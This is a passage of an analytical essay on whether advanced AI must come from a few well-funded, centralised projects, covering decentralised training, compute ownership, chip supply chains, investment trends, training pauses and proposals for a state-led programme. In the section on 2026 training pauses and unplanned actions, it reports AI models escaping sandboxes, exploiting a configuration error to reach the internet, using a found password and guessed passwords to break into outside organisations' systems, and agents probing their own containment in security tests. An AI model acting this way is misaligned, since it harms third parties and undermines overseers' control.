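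Open models also help defenders directly. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster. He says a hospital cannot change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

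## Whether the computing must be centralised

A developer that can pay for enough chips may not have to own them or keep them in one building. The argument's fourth premise is that the developer must gather the compute under central control, but computing can be centralised in three senses: the chips are in one place, one organisation owns or controls them, or they all come from one supply chain. Each can be true without the others. For example, a cloud company may own chips on three continents, and volunteers who pool their home computers may all have bought their chips from Nvidia.

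### Why ordinary training needs fast links

In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and process a different part of the same batch of text. Each group calculates a gradient, a list of how to change every parameter to improve the model's predictions. The groups then average their gradients and all make the same change, so that their copies stay identical. Chips update each other several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

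A gradient contains one number for each parameter, so exchanging it takes a very fast connection. Links between servers in a data centre carry tens of gigabytes a second, whereas a typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits a second, over a thousand times less. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, with 32 bits for each number and a factor of 2 for sending and receiving:

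2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

That is the time for a single update. Training takes about 235,000 of them, so the whole run would last around 5,000 years.

Unreliable machines are another problem, because no group can start the next batch until the slowest has finished. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, note that Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. Meta could replace a broken chip with an identical one and restart from a saved copy, but a volunteer may switch off a computer at any moment and never reconnect it.

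DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, reduces the traffic by letting each group train alone for many steps. The groups then share only the total change to their parameters. Sharing every 500 steps instead of every step makes the model only slightly worse, but the harm grows with the number of groups. Going from one group to eight does about as much harm as cutting the training compute by a third. Epoch AI estimates that if each further eightfold increase did the same, 10,000 groups would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster to train an equally good model.

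Participants can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a run in which each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers. Each number took 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position, so the saving was

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) ≈ 146-fold

Participants kept most of what they left out of each update and added it to the next one. They exchanged updates every 30 steps, so total traffic was about 4,400 times lower than in ordinary training. Each exchange took 70 seconds and followed 20 minutes of work.

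With these methods, every participant still needs enough memory for the whole model. Pluralis Research, the company behind *Agora*, instead divides the model's layers into stages and gives each participant one stage. Participants compress their intermediate results about a hundredfold before passing them to the next stage, so someone with a single gaming graphics card can join.

### The largest models trained over the internet

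The table below shows the estimated training compute of five models trained on computers linked over the internet, using the usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens. The last column compares each with Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3's | Grok 4's compute as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | 0.19 | 8,300 |
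| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 0.92 | 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1.5 | 1,100 |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.002 | 760,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 0.08 | 19,000 |

The largest of these runs used about 1.5 times as much compute as GPT-3 did nearly six years earlier. The gap to today's frontier is probably wider than the last column shows, because Grok 4 came out in July 2025. If frontier training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs in November 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 9,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

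Several developers have claimed the record for the largest such run, often by counting parameters. 0G Labs (2026) says that it trained a model with 107 billion parameters eight months before Covenant-72B became news. Cruz writes in *Orion-100B* that the model's training run was, to his knowledge, the largest over the open internet, but his company stopped it after two days to save money. He presents it as a test of the system rather than an attempt to produce a finished model. A model with 100 billion parameters learns very little from so little text, so training compute is a much better basis for comparison.

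Covenant-72B is a usable model. It scored 67.1% on MMLU's exam questions, slightly above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which scored 65.6% and took nearly twice the compute. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the two models' data and training methods differed, so the result does not show that training over the internet is more efficient. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *ImportAI 449* that people would have been pleased with such a model in 2023 or 2024. Consilience scored 24.2%, no better than guessing among four answers. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes that training run as a test that showed its Psyche network could train large models over ordinary connections.

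These projects also differ in how open they are to small participants. At least 70 participants contributed to Covenant-72B, but no more than 20 at a time, and each was expected to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Cruz estimates that such a machine costs about $50 an hour. INTELLECT-1 and Consilience accepted only approved participants, and Cruz's company rented all 48 chips for Orion-100B itself. Pluralis-8B comes closest to volunteers pooling home computers. It took 40 days to train on 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, at 63% of the efficiency of a conventional H100 cluster.

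Many people owned the chips used in these runs, but each run still had a central organisation in charge that an outsider could have identified. Covenant AI chose the model and the data, and it changed the training schedule when fewer participants than expected took part. Its software scored each contribution and selected which ones to use. Pluralis ran the service that admitted new machines and assigned them to stages.

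### How far internet training could grow

Epoch AI thinks that training at frontier scale over the internet is technically feasible, and that the harder problem is finding enough chips. It estimates that the largest of these runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both rates continued, a thousandfold gap would close in

ln(1,000) ÷ ln(20 ÷ 5) ≈ 5 years

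Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half, but recent growth has been slower. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 did some 15 months earlier, which is roughly fivefold growth a year and no faster than the frontier. The two runs from the middle of 2026 were smaller. These projects give little reason to expect the gap to close soon, though they are too few to establish a new trend.

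Epoch AI estimated how large a network might become by looking at two earlier projects that combined many people's machines. Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would provide about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as much as training GPT-4 took. Bitcoin's network contains about $30 billion of equipment and infrastructure. The same money spent on AI chips would pay for a site of about a gigawatt, enough to train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

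Epoch AI concludes from these comparisons that today's decentralised training networks could grow between 30-fold and 3,000-fold, but are unlikely to catch up with the frontier this decade. Growth near the upper figure would depend more on paying participants than on their enthusiasm. Bitcoin miners buy equipment because mining earns them money, and their specialised machines cannot train language models. A training network would have to offer similar rewards, but its customers could usually get more computing for their money from a data centre.

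The starting point may also be lower than Epoch AI assumed. Epoch put the effective computing rate of the network that trained Covenant-72B at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. With 20 participants, the batch sizes and times that Lidin and colleagues report imply about 186,000 tokens a second, or 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, which is less than a tenth of Epoch's figure.

### Companies that link their own sites

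*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes these community projects from large companies that spread a run over several of their own data centres. The companies can afford private fibre-optic cables, which let them train in the ordinary way, exchanging updates at every step. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips in two data centres roughly 1,000 kilometres apart, and reports over 96% of the speed it achieved in a single data centre. Nvidia sells equipment for such networks, but independent calculations are consistent with its result.

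The most detailed of these is in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, which describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run divided between 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be near a gas power station with spare capacity, and 4,800 kilometres of cable would connect them. The chips would need about five seconds to process each batch, while a signal travelling at 5 microseconds per kilometre would cover the whole length of the cable in only 24 milliseconds.

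Epoch AI assumes that data centres training a model with 72 trillion parameters would exchange gradients over a connection with 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Each exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. Even if the chips sat idle during every exchange, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

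Companies still prefer large single sites. A network of sites has more parts that can fail, and future training methods might require more communication than long-distance cables can carry. A developer that spreads out to find electricity also needs permits and local consent for each extra site. Epoch AI expects companies to use single sites up to about a gigawatt and to spread out mainly for runs above 10 gigawatts. Each of those distributed sites would still draw hundreds of megawatts, far more than a volunteer's home computer.

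### Who uses the chips and who owns them

No single company controls most of the world's AI computing. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the operating total at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together probably used less than half. A later update by Epoch AI gives central estimates for each, measured as the equivalent number of H100 chips:

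- OpenAI: 1.74 million
- Google DeepMind: 1.58 million
- Anthropic: 1.19 million
- Meta's AI laboratory: 1.00 million
- SpaceXAI: 0.62 million

These add up to about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's main estimate of the world's operating capacity is 16 million, so the five had 38% of it. If new chips take six months to install rather than three, only 12 million were operating and the five had 51%. The individual estimates are uncertain too, especially for Google DeepMind, whose figure might be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to systems for jobs such as recommending videos and choosing advertisements.

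The biggest users of AI computing often don't own it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI computing, but roughly half of its capacity goes to its cloud business. Anthropic has also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, from its competitor SpaceXAI.

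A newcomer with enough money could also rent the chips. Grok 4's 246 million chip-hours, spread over 100 days, would take about 100,000 H100s, or 0.6% of the 16 million operating at the end of 2025. At $2 per chip-hour, the rent would be about $490 million. The newcomer would also have to pay for experiments, and it would need chips with fast links between them. Few owners can offer 100,000 of those at once, so it may have to choose among a handful of companies, some of which develop competing models.

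Renting computing power may become harder if the leading AI companies take a larger share of it. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that two companies with 20% of the total would have about 80% within five years if they kept quadrupling their computing power each year while the total tripled. This is a simple projection, not a forecast. But the hourly price of renting a chip had already risen by about 30% in the first months of 2026, probably because of demand from OpenAI and Anthropic.

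Governments can also provide the computing. The group behind BLOOM trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer near Paris, using 384 of Nvidia's A100 chips for about three and a half months. The computing was centralised in one place, but hundreds of researchers from different countries and institutions took part, and no company had to own the machine or pay for the run.

BLOOM matched GPT-3's scale two years later, but public projects would need far more money to match the frontier today. Training Grok 4 took about 1,350 times as much compute as training BLOOM, enough to occupy BLOOM's 384 chips for nearly 400 years. Public bodies are limited by their budgets rather than by what they can organise, since a government that wanted a frontier model could buy or rent the chips as a company does.

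Donors can fill part of the gap. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a non-profit project that received its computing from the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses 23 billion for each token, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December 2026. That would take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is eight times as much as GPT-3 and five times as much as Covenant-72B, but a two-hundredth of Grok 4's total. It would cost about $3.5 million on H100s rented at $2 an hour and running at 40% utilisation. A single gift can therefore support a larger run than any of the internet projects has managed, but the researchers then depend on the donor for the next one.

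### A few suppliers behind every chip

Developers have much less choice about who makes their chips. INTELLECT-1 ran on Nvidia H100s, Covenant-72B on Nvidia B200s and Orion-100B on Nvidia A100s, so spreading these runs over the internet did not reduce the developers' dependence on one chip designer. The table gives approximate market positions in 2025 for the main steps in producing an advanced AI chip.

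| Step | Main companies | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chip | Nvidia, followed by Google and Amazon | Nvidia has more than half of AI computing capacity |
| Making the machines that print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands) | All machines that use extreme ultraviolet light |
| Manufacturing the chip | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% of the most advanced chips |
| Supplying high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Nearly all from these three, about half from SK Hynix |
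| Packaging the chip and memory together | TSMC | Most advanced AI chips |

High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that supplies data fast enough to keep the processor busy. Packaging joins these stacks to the processor so closely that they work almost as one component. A shortage of either memory or packaging capacity can delay finished chips even if the factory has made enough processors.

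Even with competition between chip designers, AI developers depend on the same suppliers. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips give developers an alternative to Nvidia, and Anthropic uses both. But TSMC manufactures all three companies' main AI chips, and the chips all need memory from the same few firms. An interruption at TSMC would affect nearly every frontier developer at about the same time, wherever its data centres were and whoever owned them. This dependence also means that regulators have only a few companies to deal with.

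This arrangement lasts because competitors need years of experience and factories that cost tens of billions of dollars. The mathematics of training does not require it, since a chip from any manufacturer can multiply the same numbers. China is building its own supply chain but has no access to ASML's most advanced machines. China's progress could make chip production less concentrated over time without making AI cheaper to train.

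### How much centralisation the argument can count on

With today's methods, efficient training requires fast links within large groups of chips. This is the only technical necessity among the three senses of centralisation. A company can connect several sites at little extra cost, so the chips need not all be in one place. Economic forces tend to concentrate control among a few owners, but rented chips and public money can counteract this, at least for those with several hundred million dollars. The supply chain is currently the most concentrated of the three.

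The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that one company must own all the chips and keep them in one building. There is good evidence for a weaker version, that for now a frontier run needs large, tightly connected clusters and an organisation to direct them. The owners of a few hundred machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, have trained a small model together over the internet, but training Grok 4 took about 19,000 times as much compute.

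## Whether the investment must be sustained and the project deliberate

In 2020, several technology companies could have paid for a model many times larger than GPT-3. Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, noticed the unspent money soon after GPT-3 appeared and expected companies to use it within months, but nobody built such a model for years. Even when the money and chips are available, somebody has to decide to start a training run. This delay helps to test the fifth premise, that the spending must continue for years, and conclusion A, that advanced AI will be the deliberate project of a few rich actors.

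### The overhang argument

An overhang occurs when the means to build a powerful system exist before anyone realises it. Jones had in mind unspent money as well as hardware. When somebody does realise and builds the system, it is much more capable than anyone expected.

Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in computing and perhaps $10 million in staff. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment, which Jones rounded to $100 billion combined. A $1 billion model with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have taken about 1% of that total. Waymo, the driverless-car company, was already raising $2 billion at a time for a product that was much further from making money.

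Computing might also have become cheaper. Jones calculated that GPT-3's computing had cost about $1,000 per petaflop/s-day, whereas gaming cards could in theory supply the same amount for $25. At that price, GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days would have cost $91,000. Jones treated this as a lower bound that nobody would reach in practice, because otherwise someone would have built GPT-3 much sooner.

Jones then considered what else might hold companies back. A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would need about 10 trillion tokens of text, which Jones expected developers to find. (DeepSeek-V3 later trained on 14.8 trillion.) Chips looked scarcer, because a single project 100 times the size of GPT-3 would have used about three months of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Competition might also discourage investment. Jones saw no equivalent of a drug patent to protect a trained model, so rivals could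 drive the profit towards zero.

The sudden jump in training compute did not happen. DeepMind's Gopher used only 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3. GPT-4 used about 67 times as much as GPT-3, but it came out almost three years later. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 1,600 times as much as GPT-3, and renting the chips to train it would have cost an estimated $490 million. Nine months after writing the essay, Jones called it "shrill" and admitted that persuading the people who controlled the budgets was much harder than he had thought.

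Jones was therefore right that companies could afford much larger models, but wrong about how soon they would pay for them. One commenter on the essay suggested at the time that Google and DeepMind had plenty of money but did not believe that simply making models larger would work, whereas OpenAI had bet that it would. This supports the claim that large AI projects are deliberate, since money alone produced none for years. It also means that cost did not hold back OpenAI's richest rivals. Once executives believed in scale, budgets rose very fast. Wall Street's forecast for AI-related capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

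### What would happen if the money stopped

If investors stopped funding AI, the existing models would still work. Their parameters are files on a disk, and customers already pay more than the models cost to run. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16 billion, nearly seven times the $2.38 billion it spent on computing for paying customers.

The chips would also keep working, since an H100 does as many operations per second in its fourth year as in its first. The chips that OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six days, although OpenAI also needs them to serve customers and run experiments.

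OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, however, and would lose them if they could not pay. The owners would then look for other customers, probably at lower prices. A financial crisis could therefore slow the leading companies and make large training runs affordable for smaller ones.

Spending is more likely to stop growing than to stop altogether. Converting each source of growth into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index gives a rough estimate of how much a halt in spending growth would matter. Ten times the compute adds about 15 points.

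| What grows each year | Growth | Points added a year |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest runs | 3.5-fold | 8 |
| Computing per dollar | 1.49-fold | 3 |
| Efficiency of methods, at the slower estimate | 3-fold | 7 |

Without growth in spending, the yearly gain would drop from 18 points to 10. If methods improve sixfold a year, they contribute 12 points, and growth in spending accounts for about a third of the total. Both totals are higher than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured, so only the proportions are useful. These suggest that if spending stopped growing, progress would continue at half to two-thirds of its present speed.

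Even that may be optimistic, because developers find better methods by running experiments, and a fixed budget would have to cover both the experiments and the final training runs. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the most valuable improvements in methods depended on increasingly large training runs.

A company that wants to stay at the frontier therefore has to keep increasing its spending for as long as its rivals do. But whether advanced AI needs many more years of such growth depends on how far away it is. If two more years of growth would be enough, running out of money in the third year would not prevent advanced AI.

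### How much of the spending relies on outside finance

Anthropic has promised to buy far more computing than its present income could cover. NDTV Profit (2026) puts its compute and infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion, or about 11 years of revenue at the end-of-October rate of about $81 billion a year. Forlini had reported planned spending of up to $567 billion, but the two figures may not cover the same contracts.

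Anthropic raised about $79 billion before fees in November by selling 956 million new shares at $83 each, and a private sale brought in another $26 billion. The total of $105 billion is 12% of its $900.9 billion in commitments, but it would pay for more than two and a half years of computing at the third-quarter rate. Spending the full $900.9 billion at that rate would take more than 20 years, so the size of the commitments shows how much Anthropic expects to grow.

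Anthropic warns in its prospectus that some of its suppliers also need outside lenders and credit support to buy chips, and that capacity it has already contracted for might arrive late, cost more or never arrive. A developer with plenty of cash could therefore still lose computing capacity if a bank refused to lend to its supplier.

Even the largest technology companies are close to investing more cash than their operations generate. Epoch AI found that combined capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle grew about 70% a year between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, grew about 23% a year. On those trends, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

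Oracle had already passed that point when Epoch AI made the calculation, and Amazon was about to. If the trends continue, Alphabet would reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier or adjusting it for seasonality moves the date for the companies combined by about a quarter in either direction.

A company whose spending exceeds its cash flow can use its savings, borrow or sell shares. If the trends continued, the five companies would need to fund 28% of their capital spending in these ways one year after the crossover, and 48% after two years. The Decoder reports that Alphabet has already raised $85 billion by selling shares, and that Amazon has sold bonds. FactSet (2026) reports that these companies now also use large leasing arrangements to pay for data centres.

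All five companies remained profitable. They pay for a server when they buy it, but their accounts spread the cost over the years they use it, so a company that spends $10 billion on servers with a five-year life subtracts only $2 billion from its profit each year. Amazon's operating cash flow rose 30% to $148.5 billion in the year to March 2026, but its free cash flow, the part left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion.

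OpenAI is in a weaker position than the companies that supply it. Its adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. If losses stayed at that level, it would need about $44 billion a year from investors, lenders or its own reserves.

Anthropic's accounts show that a frontier developer's revenue can cover its operating costs, at least for a while. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, its revenue rose 47% to $16.96 billion, but it made an operating loss of $567 million. It spent nearly nine times the amount of that loss on expensive short-term computing that quarter. It could perhaps have avoided the loss by buying less, but it would have had less capacity for customers and research.

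For now, investors are willing to pay for the growth. They asked for nearly seven times as many Anthropic shares as the company had planned to sell. The spending depends much more on that willingness than on the income the models already earn. If investors changed their minds, some developers would have to slow down within months, but a company with Anthropic's revenue could probably keep training models at close to the present scale.

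### Why the growth has to slow

Capital spending cannot grow 70% a year indefinitely, because it would eventually exceed the whole economy. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimates that AI data centres and their equipment took about 0.8% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026. If this investment grew 70% a year while GDP grew an assumed 5%, the time to reach a given share would be

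years = ln(share ÷ 0.8%) ÷ ln(1.70 ÷ 1.05)

Investment would reach 2% of GDP at the start of 2028, 5% at the end of 2029, 10% in 2031 and 20% in late 2032. Nobody knows at what share investors would stop, but based on this calculation, a marked slowdown is likely between 2028 and 2032. The main exception would be if AI made the economy grow much faster.

These dates are approximate because the 70% rate covers five companies' worldwide spending, while the 0.8% covers everyone's investment in the United States. Slower growth would also push the dates back. At 40% a year, investment would not reach 5% of GDP until 2032.

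Epoch AI has estimated that planned data-centre campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts would have enough power for training runs of between 10²⁸ and 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The top of that range is 600 times the compute used to train Grok 4. The study did not include a thorough analysis of investment decisions, so it shows how large a training run the power supply would allow, but not whether investors will keep paying for larger runs.

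Jones thought competition would limit how much developers could spend on a model. On this view, the market could pay for models costing $1 billion each, but competing developers would struggle to earn enough from a $1 trillion model. Spending on that scale would need a government or companies far larger than any in 2020.

If the leaders' spending levelled off while chips and methods kept improving, followers would catch up faster, which would weaken the argument.

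### Training runs that start and stop by decision

A training run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars is a deliberate project, because the developer has to reserve the chips, prepare the data and assign staff months in advance. The spending then has to continue throughout the run. At the estimated rental price, a run like Grok 4's costs about $5 million a day for 100 days, and the company can stop it on any day.

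OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped or delayed training twice in 2026.

| Company | What it stopped | When | Whether it has resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | August | Yes, with the largest run restarting on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning | Summer | Yes, after several weeks |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its most advanced models | September | Yes, on 1 October |
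| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | From November | Not by early December |

OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, a restricted environment meant to keep it away from other computers. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also moved resources to safety work. Anthropic's summer pause came after Claude took unauthorised actions on the internet. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) notes that Anthropic had earlier said it would not need to pause if people followed its safety rules.

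OpenAI paused training again in September because a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

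In an essay of 30 November, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Dario Amodei says that Anthropic's latest delay was meant to allow better security for its model's parameters and better alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. The delay did not follow an incident, and it runs from November to at least January. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds that smaller research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if security has not improved enough by January. Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in pre-training a new model, which may be the same delay.

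These pauses are good evidence that a company can stop a training run when it wants to, but weaker evidence that it could abandon the larger project, because all the completed pauses lasted weeks and each company went back to training. Amodei considers six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* also quotes him describing stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop advanced AI first.

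Financial pressure also limits what a company will decide. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to investors who want new models quickly. That is an outside interpretation, but a company that has just sold $79 billion of new shares does have an incentive to move quickly. Each training run may be deliberate even though no company feels free to stop training new models.

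### Abilities and actions that nobody planned

A company decides how much compute to use, what data to train on and which tasks to reward, but it does not choose each ability that results. GPT-3 is the standard example. *The Scaling Hypothesis* reports that the model's gains from greater size surprised most people, including the essay's own author. The team at OpenAI had bet on scale and may have been less surprised, but they could not have listed in advance everything that users would get the model to do.

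Several companies also found in 2026 that their models had done things nobody had asked for. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that Claude had broken into three outside organisations. In September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, Google disclosed that Gemini had got into three companies' systems in May, guessing passwords in one case.

UA.News' *Anthropic halted AI model training for more than a month* reports that an outside partner mistakenly left the environment for Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, and that some models worked on real computers for 10 to 34 hours. When one early model could not complete its task, it kept trying, found a stored password and used it to take control of somebody else's system.

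These cases are better evidence of unplanned actions than of unforeseen abilities. The companies were testing how well their models could hack, so they knew the models might have some skill at it. They did not intend the models to hack outsiders, and some companies took months to find out or to tell the public. A budget committee that approved the training could not have prevented this, because the error was in the test environment.

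Advanced AI might arrive in a similar way. A company could approve a training run to produce a better programming assistant and get a system that can do most other intellectual work. The spending would be deliberate, but nobody would have decided to build that system on that date. Conclusion A therefore holds for the project but not for everything the finished model can do.

Jones's essay also weakens the claim that nobody will invent advanced AI in a garage. If rich companies could overlook an opportunity they could easily afford for years, a cheap method might go unnoticed for just as long.

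### Comparisons with the Manhattan Project and Apollo

People who think of advanced AI as one vast project often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, or the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009) compares the costs of these two projects with those of the American government's less successful research into new energy sources.

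| Programme | Total cost in 2008 dollars | Share of US GDP in the peak year |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 0.1% |

Some comparisons give 0.8% for Apollo, but that figure covers all of NASA's spending at the time. Only about two-thirds of NASA's money went to Apollo in its best-funded year.

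American investment in AI data centres is already 0.8% of GDP, about twice the peak share of either programme. But that money comes from many competing companies, and much of it goes to serving customers. No single AI developer comes close to either programme's peak share. Anthropic's computing bill for the third quarter of 2026 would come to about $40 billion over a full year, or 0.13% of GDP, a third of the Manhattan Project's peak share.

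The Manhattan Project also shows that the planners of a deliberate project may know little about what it will cost. They first estimated $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but the project had cost $2.2 billion by 1946, about 15 times as much. Most members of Congress did not know what they were paying for, and the Secretary of War discouraged those who asked.

Stine argues that both programmes had an advantage over energy research because each had one concrete goal and the government was the customer. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted, and its products had to succeed in the market. AI resembles energy research in both respects. There is no agreement on what would count as finishing, and most of the buyers are businesses and private users. Unlike energy research, though, AI already has private investors paying for it.

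### Proposals for a government-led project

*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, is the best-known case for state involvement. He predicted that the American government would lead some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that a start-up could not protect AGI from foreign spies and should not control such a powerful technology.

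In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI its top recommendation. The US Department of Energy has repeatedly made the same comparison, as did President Trump in November 2025 when he launched the Genesis Mission, which combines the department's supercomputers and scientific data to speed up research with AI. The mission is much narrower than the commission's proposal, since it does not pool the leading companies' chips in one project.

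Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what a full national project could achieve. They imagined that the government started it, combined the private sector's chips and spent a share of GDP similar to the Manhattan Project's or NASA's at its peak. At the NASA share, that meant $244 billion a year for three years. They calculated the largest possible training run as

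0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 100 days × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The 0.8 is the share of the money spent on hardware. The sum in brackets covers the three years of purchases, with chips giving 30% more computing per dollar each year. The 0.4 is utilisation, and the final 2 accounts for switching to less precise numbers, which chips process twice as fast.

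Berg and Ho also projected Nvidia's sales to American customers, which implied the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Their final estimate was 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4 and roughly two years ahead of the existing trend. It was also about ten times Aschenbrenner's estimate for a data centre of that scale.

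Such a run would need 7.4 gigawatts in one place, which is more than New York City uses on average and about seven times the electrical power that today's largest site has for computing. Berg and Ho think this is possible. Power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the Defense Production Act lets the government have its orders filled first. New gas plants for the project might cost only about $8 billion.

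The estimate leaves out several problems. A war over Taiwan might both give the government a reason to start the project and cut off its supply of chips. Very large runs also need test runs first, which money can't shorten much. Berg and Ho also assume ample political support, and point out that the original Manhattan Project forced homeowners to move. That support is harder to take for granted after the votes against data centres in November 2026.

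### Whether a state project is needed

Berg and Ho neither recommend nor predict a national project, and their figures suggest that AI does not need one. Without a government programme, private companies are now investing about the share of GDP that Berg and Ho's larger scenario required. By December 2026 nobody had pooled the chips, so the run they described for the end of 2027 is unlikely to happen on schedule.

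A state project would mainly help by pooling resources and giving the work priority. Berg and Ho estimate that combining the country's AI computing would let the largest project use four to five times as much as it otherwise could, bringing progress forward by about a year. That gain is small if the only goal is for advanced AI to exist eventually, but it would matter a great deal in a contest between countries, where a lead of six to twelve months already counts as large.

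Pooling would also have drawbacks. A company that gave up its chips would lose the customers who help pay for them, so taxpayers would have to replace some of the private money. A single project might also try fewer ideas than several rivals do. OpenAI's bet on scale succeeded after richer companies with different beliefs had decided against making it, and a single central programme in 2020 might well have made the same choice as those companies.

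A state project would not necessarily provide steadier funding than investors do. In all three programmes that Stine studied, funding rose quickly and then fell quickly. The Manhattan Project ended once it had produced the bomb, and Apollo ended a few years after the first landing. Energy research lost much of its budget in the 1980s, when oil became cheap again, although it had not reached its goals.

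## How expensive compute helps regulators, and where that help ends

Conclusion B is that governments can anticipate and govern advanced AI because only a few large projects can produce it. This reasoning holds up fairly well for the largest developers but is much weaker for developers half a year behind them, who can reach similar capabilities with a small fraction of the compute.

### Why chips are easier to govern than ideas

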